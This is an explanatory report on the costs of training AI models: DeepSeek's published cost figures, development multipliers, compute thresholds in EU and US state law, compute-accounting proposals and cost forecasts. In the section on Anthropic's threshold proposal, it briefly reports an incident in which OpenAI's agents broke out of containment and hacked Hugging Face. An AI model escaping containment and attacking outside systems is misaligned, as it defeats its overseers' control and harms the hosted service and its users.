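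The reader had a stronger argument about how much of the hardware cost to assign to GPT-4. In the reader's hypothetical example, OpenAI bought 25,000 A100 chips for $375 million and used them for 18 months, with six months for testing, three for the final run and nine for serving users. Only half of the purchase price, or $188 million, should then count as a training cost. The final run's share is $62.5 million, close to the rental estimate, and K is 3. Cottier and colleagues later estimated the hardware cost of GPT-4's whole development at $90 million, compared with Edelman's estimate of about $400 million.

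Edelman was less confident in this choice than in any other in the report, but made it because depreciation is hard to calculate when the market changes quickly, and the resale value of the chips depends on whether AI models turn out to be profitable. Another reader, who had managed large cloud budgets, said that real costs always exceed a simple depreciation figure, because chips rarely move straight from training to full-time use elsewhere.

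Edelman wanted to know, among other things, how much capital someone would need to train a leading model without loans or outside help. The purchase price is the right measure for that question, because a newcomer with no cluster would have needed several hundred million dollars before starting.

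## Checking a headline figure: DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model called V3 and reported that training it had cost $5.576 million. A month later this figure helped set off the largest one-day loss of market value in Nvidia's history. DeepSeek published nearly everything needed to check the figure. It is plausible for the final training run, which is all it covers, but many people compared it with much broader costs.

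### What DeepSeek reported

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks the cost down by stage, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for an Nvidia H800:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer contexts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

Pretraining took 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, so the full 14.8 trillion tokens took 54 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips. DeepSeek says the costs include "only the official training" and exclude earlier research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also reports never having to return to an earlier copy of the model, so the run itself probably wasted little chip time.

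Readers still get these numbers wrong. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a test of AI systems that write research reports, includes a report that gave V3's training time as "2,788M" GPU hours, a thousand times too many. An automatic fact-checker caught this error but wrongly claimed that the $5.6 million was an outside estimate and not in DeepSeek's paper. The human reviewer marked this judgement as correct. Multiplication would have exposed the unit error, since 2,788 million hours at $2 an hour would cost $5.6 billion.

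### Do the operations fit the chip-hours?

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The 6ND rule gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Dividing the total number of operations in pretraining by its 2.664 million chip-hours gives about 343 trillion operations per second for each chip. Denain and Wu use the H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers, 989 trillion operations per second, which implies a utilisation of 35%. But DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the peak speed and halves the implied utilisation to about 17%.

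Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* puts utilisation at 23%, because it assumes a slower version of the H800. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, describes the faster version. It also counts about 250 billion operations per token, where the 6ND rule gives 222 billion. With that count, utilisation is 39% of the 16-bit peak, or just under 20% of the 8-bit peak.

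Any of these values is believable for a large mixture-of-experts run. If DeepSeek had really used ten times as many chip-hours, its chips would have run at under 2% of their 8-bit peak, which would be very low for pretraining.

Epoch AI thought the puzzle was why the run had cost so much. The likely reason is communication between chips. DeepSeek spread the model's experts over many chips, so each token's data had to travel between chips to reach eight experts in each of 58 layers. Epoch AI calculates that sending the data to the experts in the forward pass alone would have taken more than 11 days over the network between servers. The results also have to be sent back, and the backward pass needs its own transfers, so communication could have taken longer than the whole run did. DeepSeek avoided this by sending each token to experts on at most four servers and computing while data was being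 transferred.

The check can't prove that DeepSeek told the truth. Anyone can count the parameters, because DeepSeek published the model, but outsiders can't verify the number of tokens. If DeepSeek had reported half the true number of tokens and half the true chip-hours, the calculated utilisation would be the same.

The rental price is also an assumption, since DeepSeek did not rent the servers (DatacenterDynamics, *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions*). At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the range Denain and Wu consider realistic for Chinese developers, the same chip time would cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million.

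### The experiments outside the $5.6 million

DeepSeek describes some of the excluded experiments in the same report. Most of them compared two versions of a small model, with 2.4 billion active parameters, and two versions of a larger one, with 20.9 billion. The 6ND rule gives a rough cost for each comparison:

| What DeepSeek tested | Runs | Tokens per run, trillion | Compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
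| Predicting an extra token at each position | 2 small, 2 large | 1.33 small, 0.54 large | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| A new way to balance work between experts | 2 small, 2 large | 1.33 small, 0.58 large | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic | 2 small, 2 large | 1.33 small, about 0.9 large | 2.6 × 10^23 |
| A coarser form of 8-bit rounding | 1 small | about 0.3 | 0.04 × 10^23 |

These runs add up to about 6 × 10^23 operations, or 19% of V3's pretraining, and would cost about $1 million at the same price per operation. The total would be lower if DeepSeek reused some runs in more than one comparison, but it excludes several smaller experiments for which the report gives no token counts. The development multiplier, K, was therefore probably at least 1.2.

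All these runs tested design choices, not hyperparameters. The coarser rounding made the small model diverge, which would have been much more expensive to discover in the final run. Zhao and colleagues explain that DeepSeek tested each technique extensively on small models, did minimal tuning at large scale and then did a single full training run. Gwern suspected the same pattern for GPT-3.

With Cottier and colleagues' range for K, 1.2 to 4, the computing for V3's whole development would have cost $7 million to $22 million. That still wouldn't cover all the research V3 depended on. The cost table has no line for V3's attention design, which DeepSeek had developed for its previous model, V2, or for the internal R1-series model that generated reasoning examples for V3's post-training.

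### How the figure spread in January 2025

The $5.576 million figure attracted little public attention until DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. A week later, Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. TechSpot, a technology news site, attributed the $600 billion loss in market value to the claim that DeepSeek had trained R1 with a fraction of the resources of big technology companies, and asked why others would still need to spend billions on Nvidia's chips. But the $5.576 million was the cost of V3, not R1, and the billions other companies spent on chips covered far more than single training runs.

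Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, objected to this comparison in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, disclosing that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* notes that recent reports had suggested billions. If "a few" means $20 million to $50 million, Sonnet cost about four to nine times as much as V3, not hundreds of times as much. GPT-4o, which DeepSeek also compared with V3, cost an estimated $30 million, about five times as much as V3.

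Amodei argued that a gap of this size was normal. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year, and he judged V3 to be worse than the leading American models by an amount equivalent to a twofold difference in compute. Together these factors would make a model like V3 about eight times cheaper to train than American models developed a year earlier. Both factors are his own judgements, and he was leading a competitor and arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China. But he accepted DeepSeek's $6 million for the run itself and disputed only what people compared it with.

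In *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) called the $6 million headline "wrong". They compared it to treating the cost of one item on a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. They believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H800. They estimated that its servers had cost about $1.6 billion to buy, with another $944 million in operating costs.

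TechSpot then reported a claim that DeepSeek's "true costs" were $1.6 billion, which was the opposite mistake. Patel and colleagues had estimated the cost of all the servers DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it. The two companies used these servers for trading, research and serving users as well as training.

The two figures are compatible. V3's 2,048 chips are 4% of 50,000, so their share of $1.6 billion is about $66 million. At Cottier and colleagues' depreciation rate of 32% a year, a 57-day run would use up about $3.3 million of that value. The $5.6 million rental cost is 1.7 times as much, close to the usual ratio of two between rental and amortised costs. This estimate is rough because it treats all the chips as equally expensive.

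Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, defended the figure in the week of the crash. After going through the arithmetic, he concluded that the burden of proof was on the doubters, but added that "you can't replicate DeepSeek the company for $5.576 million". Epoch AI also found no evidence of under-reporting. Some were suspicious partly because V3 did better than Meta's Llama 3 70B, which had taken about twice the compute to train. Epoch AI attributed this to design improvements that the Llama model lacked.

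### What R1's $294,000 paid for

The first version of DeepSeek's paper on R1 gave no computing costs. Patel and colleagues thought this was deliberate, because the amount would show that DeepSeek had more chips than people believed. DeepSeek published the costs in a later version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), again at $2 per H800 hour:

| Work | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
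| Creating examples for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero was an earlier reasoning model, trained by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek started both models from V3-Base, the version of V3 before post-training, and the table excludes the cost of V3-Base. Adding its pretraining and long-context training brings the total to about $5.9 million, of which the reasoning work is 5%. DeepSeek also ran preliminary experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips, which the table also excludes.

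A budget of $294,000 is about right for a company that downloads V3-Base and already knows the training recipe, but far too low for anyone starting from nothing.

TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* reports that R1 trained for 80 hours on 512 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, that comes to $82,000. The other $212,000 of the $294,000 total paid for R1-Zero and the fine-tuning examples.

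Before the disclosure, Epoch AI had estimated that the same work cost about $1 million, more than three times the actual cost. It assumed that R1-Zero made 65,536 attempts at problems in each training step, but the real number was 512. Over 10,400 steps, that is 5.3 million attempts. If they averaged 4,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumed, generating them and training on them would take about 6 × 10^21 operations. Spread over 101,000 chip-hours, that is less than 2% of the H800's 16-bit peak, and even attempts twice as long would keep it below 4%. Epoch AI had dismissed a utilisation of around 5% as unrealistic. It therefore overestimated both the operations and the utilisation, and because these errors partly cancelled out, its dollar estimate was much closer than its estimate of the operations.

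### GLM-5 and the cost of a whole company's research

Z.ai released GLM-5 in 2026, a year after the argument over DeepSeek. If GLM-5 cost $200 million to $300 million, that would equal about seven to ten months of the company's total spending on research compute, at its rate for the first half of 2025.

The final run was probably much cheaper. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for each token, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up* (2026). The agency blog Digital Applied puts its pretraining text at 28.5 trillion tokens, which is weaker evidence than a technical report. The 6ND rule then gives

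6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion = 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP,

about twice as many as for V3. With the prices and utilisation that Denain and Wu assume for Z.ai's earlier models, pretraining would have cost between $8 million and $38 million, with a middle value of about $18 million.

At the middle value, a development cost of $200 million to $300 million implies a K of 11 to 17, well above even Olmo 3's 5.6. At the most expensive end, it implies a K of 5 to 8, which is harder to rule out. Reinforcement learning could also have made the final run more expensive than this calculation assumes. Still, a total of that size very likely includes research for other models.

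### A checklist for training cost claims

1. Scope: does the figure cover one run, the development of one model, or all of a company's research? Compare it only with figures of the same scope.
2. Stage: does it include pretraining, post-training or both?
3. Price basis: is it a rental price, an amortised cost or the purchase price of the hardware?
4. Chip-hours or operations: which did the source start from? If both are available, work out the utilisation. For pretraining, a result below 5% or above 60% suggests a mistake in the units, the peak speed or the number of active parameters.
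5. Base model: did training start from an existing model, and who paid for that one?
6. Excluded experiments: does the developer say what it left out, and does it describe any of those runs in enough detail to price them?
7. Who is speaking: does the source have the company's records or is it estimating from outside, and would it benefit from a high or a low number?

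## Using compute and cost estimates in law and policy

Several AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set number of operations, called a compute threshold. A developer near the threshold, like someone comparing cost claims, has to decide whether to count only the final run or also the experiments that led to it. The laws in force leave most experiments out. Some proposals from late 2026 would instead measure all the research compute a company uses.

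### Why lawmakers use training compute

More training compute generally makes a model more capable, and possibly more dangerous. Developers have to plan the compute for a large run in advance, so a regulator can learn about a model before anyone can test it. Large runs are also so expensive that a high compute threshold exempts all but the best-funded developers.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) weighs these advantages against the drawbacks and calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk. Some models trained with a lot of compute may pose little danger, and some trained with much less may be very dangerous.

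The European Union and some American states use compute thresholds. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most powerful models. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the strictest state bills failed, and those that passed were more modest and close to what companies already did.

### The EU's threshold of 10^25

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations can count as a model with "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its provider. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

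The threshold applies to "cumulative" compute. Under an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and in particular any that directly changed its parameters. Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning therefore all count.

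The compute used to generate synthetic data also counts, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the total includes the compute for all 100. This matters for reinforcement learning. In the earlier example, where a model generates ten attempts for every two it trains on, counting only the training passes would capture 38% of the operations.

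The European Commission's guidelines exempt most experiments. They do not count compute that improves a model only through what people learn from it, such as compute used for exploratory research or failed experiments with synthetic data. A hyperparameter search on small models fits this description, and so does an abandoned run if the developer keeps none of its weights, although the guidelines do not explicitly mention either case. They also exempt evaluations, the training of reward models (which score answers during reinforcement learning), and recomputation to save memory.

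Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, creates a bigger gap. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The developer then uses it to generate 1 trillion tokens and trains a 10-billion-parameter model on them. The small model's cumulative compute is 2 × 10^23 operations for generating the text plus 6 × 10^22 for training on it. The large model's training doesn't count, so the small model's total is about a fortieth of the threshold. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* criticises rules that add up only pretraining and post-training, because they often miss distillation, synthetic data and reward models. Of these three, the EU's rules cover only synthetic data.

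Providers may estimate compute by counting operations with the 6ND rule or from the chips used and how long they ran, and the estimate must be accurate to within 30%. A reported 8 × 10^24 operations could therefore be as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Outsiders' estimates are much less accurate. Even Epoch AI's "confident" label allows an error of a factor of three, so a regulator who wants to enforce the threshold needs the developer's own records.

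According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. DeepSeek's reasoning training for R1 accounted for about 5% of the combined cost of R1 and its base model, so an outside company that did the same training on that base model would probably be exempt from those duties.

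### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. That definition doesn't mention smaller experimental models, abandoned runs or synthetic data.

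Most of the law's duties apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). According to an analysis for the California Assembly, these large developers must publish a safety framework and a transparency report for each model they release. A developer that passes only the compute threshold has lighter reporting duties.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it to resemble California's SB 53. The amended law uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

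Congress could override both states. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports on a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would block state and local laws on AI model development for three years. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December.

### Dollar tests

Earlier bills in both states also set a cost threshold in dollars. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill as it then stood, developers would calculate the cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. The bill also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

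The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had the same two conditions, 10^26 operations and $100 million. It defined compute cost as the cost of the final training run at average cloud prices, explicitly excluding experiments.

A test set in dollars depends on uncertain prices. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take 70 million H100-hours. In October 2026 that would have cost $192 million at the average price of completed rentals, and between $105 million and $490 million at the rates cloud companies advertised. Because the law required both the compute and the cost conditions to hold, the developer of a 10^26-operation run would not be covered if the price fell below $1.42 an hour, which would bring the cost under $100 million. Each new generation of chips would have the same effect.

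These are the laws and bills side by side:

| Rule | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Synthetic data | Experiments and tuning | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10^25 | Count | Counts unless public | Exempt | Exempt if no weights survive |
| SB 53 and RAISE as amended, 10^26 | Count | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| SB 1047, 10^26 and $100 million | Separate test for fine-tuning | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
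| RAISE as passed in June 2025, 10^26 and $100 million | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Left out of the cost | Left out of the cost |

A rule that does not mention synthetic data generation leaves some room for argument. A developer could say that it is a separate activity from training, and a regulator could reply that the model would not exist without it.

### A model with a development multiplier of 5

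Suppose a company with more than $500 million in revenue uses 3 × 10^25 operations for a model's final training run, and K is 5, a little below Olmo 3's. At the October 2026 rental price, the final run costs $58 million and the whole development costs $289 million. If the experiments use chips as efficiently as the final run, development takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations in total.

| Test | Counting the final run only | Counting all development |
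|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over | Over |
| SB 53 and RAISE as amended | Under | Over |
| SB 1047 and RAISE as passed in June 2025 | Under on both conditions | Over on both conditions |

Under the American laws, the result depends entirely on scope. This model is over the EU threshold either way, but scope would matter there for models with final runs between 2 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations. DeepSeek-V3's final run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so counting all development would put it over the EU threshold if its K was above 3.

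The right-hand column is less certain than it looks because K is a ratio of costs, not operations. If the company's experiments got only half as many operations per dollar as the final run, development would total 9 × 10^25 operations, and the model would fall under 10^26 even with every experiment included.

### Reasons to count only the final run

A legal duty to test or report on a model applies to that particular model, whose abilities come from the compute that shaped its weights. Much of the other research helps several models, so a developer close to a threshold could assign that research to a model already over the threshold.

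The final run is also easier to check, because a regulator can compare its operation count with the chip time it used. Checking K would require a log of every experiment, and few developers have published even a total for their experiments.

Counting all development compute could also treat similar models differently. An experienced team with a K of 1.5 and a newcomer with a K of 5 might produce equally capable models, but the newcomer would reach the threshold with a final run less than a third as large. If safety tests counted, a developer just below the threshold would have a reason to run fewer of them. The EU avoids this incentive by exempting evaluations.

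### Reasons to look wider

A compute threshold for single training runs misses most of the compute that companies use for research. Final runs accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The rest included experiments that let later models need less compute to train, so equally capable models can fall below a fixed threshold.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 10^25 in a little over two years, and a law with a threshold of 10^26 would no longer cover it.

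Barnett also measured how much compute went into such improvements, looking at 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. For each one, Barnett added up the operations used in the experiments in the paper that introduced it. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations, often because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. About half would still have been possible if regulators had capped researchers' compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, or limited them to eight H100s.

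These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the true totals were higher. But researchers under a cap would have used compute more efficiently. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount used was growing about 2.5-fold a year, which would make future caps more effective.

Barnett's results weaken the case for regulating research by its compute alone. Research that makes dangerous capabilities easier to develop can use far too little compute to fall under a limit. Barnett concludes that compute caps would need to be combined with other measures, such as legal frameworks.

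backslashN sees a similar problem for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. One such plan assumes that countries can safely publish new algorithms because every cluster large enough to exploit them is under watch. If leading models need under 10^26 operations, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough, or may be already.

### Anthropic's case for 10^25

Anthropic supported SB 53 and called 10^26 a starting point. In its Advanced AI Framework, written mainly for the US federal government, Anthropic (2026) recommended a threshold ten times lower. The proposed duties would apply to developers that meet both of these conditions:

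- they develop models that take more than 10^25 operations to train
- they earn more than $500 million a year from AI, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development

The second condition keeps the lower threshold from covering too many companies. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and many more would exceed 10^25. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than $250 million on research compute in the periods covered earlier, so at that level of spending they would probably be exempt unless their AI revenue passed $500 million.

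Anthropic's proposal uses training compute to identify the models and spending on research and development to identify the companies. This spending is a much broader measure because it includes experiments, failed runs and staff. The proposal never assigns experiments to a particular model, so it avoids the problem of dividing them between models.

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations to train. SB 53's definition of a frontier model would not cover those models, which strengthens the case for a lower threshold. IT之家 reports that McCandlish expects a threshold of 10^25 to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the recommendation look less self-serving, though the largest developers already have models above 10^26 and would gain little from opposing it.

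OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. McCandlish also blamed the compute threshold for leaving this incident outside the rules. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The state could have meant a threshold for harm rather than compute, so the case is weak evidence about where to set a compute threshold.

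Anthropic's framework acknowledges that dangerous models may need less compute in future, and suggests a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed as a basis for self-imposed limits for companies. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, but not reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would miss whatever a model gains at that stage.

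### Counting a company's research compute

In November 2026 Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed that AI companies account for all their compute and then move some of it away from making models more capable. The accounting has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the person or program that started it, and the code and data it used.
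2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and sorts the jobs by purpose.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as unrelated to capabilities.
4. An outside auditor checks the result.

Their example of a disclosure looks like this:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
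| Research and development on capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used in training | 2% |
| Classifiers that detect misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The 64% covers final runs, experiments, data generation and the company's own use of AI for research. Failed runs count the same as successful ones, so nobody has to estimate K. In a second example, where limits are in force, capabilities work falls from 66% (including the 2% later used in training) to 20%, and serving customers rises to 51%.

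The hardest step is deciding what counts as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen include anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, but admit that they can't define the category precisely. Companies would have an incentive to classify borderline projects as non-capabilities work or to move research to chips that the accounts don't cover.

Companies could also exploit the rates used to convert between chips. Suppose half of a company's official capacity consists of a chip that does twice as much useful work as its conversion rate implies. If the company ran all its capabilities research on that chip, it could report that the research used 20% of its capacity when the true share was 27%.

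Dean and Larsen judge that companies could evade their basic method if they tried, but argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with a limit of 20% could really be using 26%, which is 30% more than allowed but still a large cut from 66%.

California may try something similar. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state published expert recommendations on 18 November, including a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. A bill introduced on 7 December, SB 27, would limit the share of compute that the largest developers may use for research and development, including training, experiments and AI agents. It would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations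 and spent more than $1 billion on research and development in the past year. The bill does not yet give a percentage.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* but see several weaknesses. The cap covers only work on models above 10^25 operations, so companies could do their research with smaller models. Developers could choose how to measure their own compute. The cap would start in April 2027, but independent checks of the reported shares would not begin until October 2028.

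### Sizing public computing programmes

Governments that pay for computing need the development multiplier to estimate how much they need. SB 53 also set up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster based at the University of California, and a state agency has until January 2027 to plan its scale, according to Lawfare. If the agency based its plan on the published cost of another developer's final training run, the cluster would be too small to develop a comparable model, because that cost leaves out experiments.

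Suppose the planners want researchers to be able to build a model whose final run would cost $10 million. At $2.74 an hour, that is 3.6 million H100-hours, or 152 days on 1,000 chips:

| K | Computing cost | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (final run only) | $10 million | 5 months |
| 2.2 | $22 million | 11 months |
| 5 | $50 million | 25 months |

Staff costs are additional. Excluding company shares, they made up a fifth to a third of development cost in the four projects that Cottier and colleagues studied, so a project with a K of 2.2 would cost about $27 million to $33 million in total.

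With a K of 5, a team that receives only $10 million can afford a final run of $2 million, so it has to train a smaller model. Under the scaling law Kaplan's team published in 2020, cutting compute to a fifth raises the loss by about 8%. The team could also skip most of the experiments and hope that its settings are right, as EleutherAI partly had to do with GPT-NeoX-20B.

Since K is hard to predict, a funder could pay for the experiments first and then decide the size of the final run. The French grant for BLOOM, for example, paid for much more than the largest model's final run. Funders can also lower K for everyone by paying for experiments with public results, as a Chinese national programme did when it supported the Step Law study.

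Some projects need much less. DeepSeek's $294,000 cost for R1 suggests that a university could study reasoning by starting from an open model. It would then have to budget only for post-training and related experiments, though those experiments can cost many times as much as the final post-training run. For Olmo 3, developing the reinforcement learning stage took about 11 times as many chip-hours as all its final runs.

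## Using cost estimates in forecasts

Planners who size a computing cluster or set a threshold need to know what training will cost in several years. Forecasters usually fit a growth rate to the costs of past final runs and extend it. The forecast depends on which past runs they choose, and it applies to development cost only if K stays the same.

### How fast final runs have become more expensive

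Ben Cottier's 2023 report for Epoch AI covered 124 machine learning systems published between 2009 and 2022. The cost of their final training runs grew about 3.1-fold a year (0.49 orders of magnitude), with a 90% range of 2.3 to 3.6. For 25 unusually large systems released since late 2015, the cost grew only 1.6-fold a year, with a range of 1.3 to 2.5.

The largest systems can't grow more slowly than the rest for long, because the rest would overtake them. Cottier attributed most of the difference in growth rates to selection. The large group included early outliers such as AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, which used so much compute for its time that later systems seemed small by comparison.

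In 2024, Cottier and colleagues used a different selection of 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive when it was released. They found that the amortised cost of a final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9. Using rental prices, they found a rate of 2.5. The choice of price basis hardly affects growth, since a constant factor cancels when one year's cost is divided by another's. Leaving out models trained on Google's chips, whose costs are the hardest to estimate, raised the rate to about threefold a year.

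### How the old forecasts look now

| Forecast | Predicted | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023: most expensive run in 2025 | $380 million ($55 million–$1.5 billion) | GPT-4.5 about $390 million and Grok 4 about $500 million |
| Epoch AI, 2023: a large system at the start of 2030, on the 1.6-fold trend | $80 million ($6 million–$700 million) | GPT-4.5 was well above $80 million in 2025 |
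| Amodei, 2024: a single run in 2024 | close to $1 billion | GPT-4.5 about $390 million |
| Cottier and colleagues, 2024: most expensive publicly announced model by the start of 2027 | about $1 billion | GPT-6 Astra about $0.9 billion amortised, $1.8 billion at rental prices |

The billion-dollar forecast starts from GPT-4, at $40 million in March 2023. Growing 2.4-fold a year for 3.8 years multiplies that by 28, which gives $1.1 billion. Uncertainty in the growth rate alone gives a range of $0.6 billion to $2.3 billion. Extending the trend only to September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, gives about $860 million, close to the amortised estimate for that model. Some of this agreement must be luck, because the estimate of Astra's operations could be off by a factor of three.

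The worst forecast in the table came from the trend that included the early outliers. In 2023, Cottier did not rely on that trend alone but also made adjustments based on judgement. The resulting forecast of $380 million for 2025 was about right, although its range was so wide that the actual cost was very likely to fall within it.

Cottier also estimated when a single run would cost more than $233 billion, about 1% of American GDP in 2021. Extending the 3.1-fold trend gave 2032. A best guess, which assumed spending would slow down, gave 2040, with a 90% range of 2033 to 2062. If the cost is $0.9 billion in September 2026, it would reach that level in early 2033 by growing 2.4-fold a year, or in late 2038 by growing 1.6-fold. The faster path looks hard to sustain, because Epoch AI estimates that the whole industry's capital spending is already close to $1 trillion a year and concludes that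 speeding up the production of computing power would require dramatic economic changes.

### When the multiplier matters

If K, the ratio of development cost to the cost of the final run, is constant, both costs grow at the same rate, so forecasts of growth alone can ignore K. K still affects the level of development cost, and therefore the date at which it reaches a given amount. If costs grow 2.4-fold a year and K is 2.2, the first billion-dollar development project comes 0.9 years before the first billion-dollar final run. If K is 5.6, the value for Olmo 3, it comes two years before.

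A changing K affects growth as well. Suppose it rises from 4 to 10 over four years. Development cost then grows (10 / 4)^(1/4), or 1.26, times as fast per year as the cost of the final run:

| | Start | After four years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | $100 million | $3.3 billion | 2.4-fold |
| Development, if K stays at 4 | $400 million | $13 billion | 2.4-fold |
| Development, if K rises to 10 | $400 million | $33 billion | 3.0-fold |
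| Everything except the final run, if K rises to 10 | $300 million | $30 billion | 3.2-fold |

These values of K are only illustrative, since no project with published totals has had a K near 10. In this example, a forecaster who assumed a constant K would underestimate the final development cost by 60%.

Total compute spending has grown faster than the cost of final runs. You (November 2026) found that it was growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Dividing OpenAI's growth rate by the 2.4-fold trend for final runs would not give a valid estimate of how fast K is rising, because total spending includes serving users, and the 2.4-fold trend comes from models released up to 2023 by many developers.

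Research compute is a better comparison, but the two companies' figures give different growth rates. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on it in 2024 and was projected to spend $9 billion in 2025, a 1.8-fold rise. Anthropic spent at an annual rate of more than $11.8 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly three times its reported total for 2025. Both series are too short to establish a trend.

Anthropic can't keep quadrupling its compute spending every year for long. It was spending almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, and at that growth rate it would pass $1 trillion a year around the end of 2028, as much as the whole industry's present capital spending. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A company whose computing power grows faster than that has to take a growing share of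 the world's new chips, which it can't do indefinitely.

### GPT-5: a smaller final run and a larger research bill

In 2025, the cost of OpenAI's final training runs fell while its research spending rose. GPT-5, released in August, very probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which had come out six months earlier, while research compute increased.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to advances in post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get an equally good model by spending $20 million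 on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

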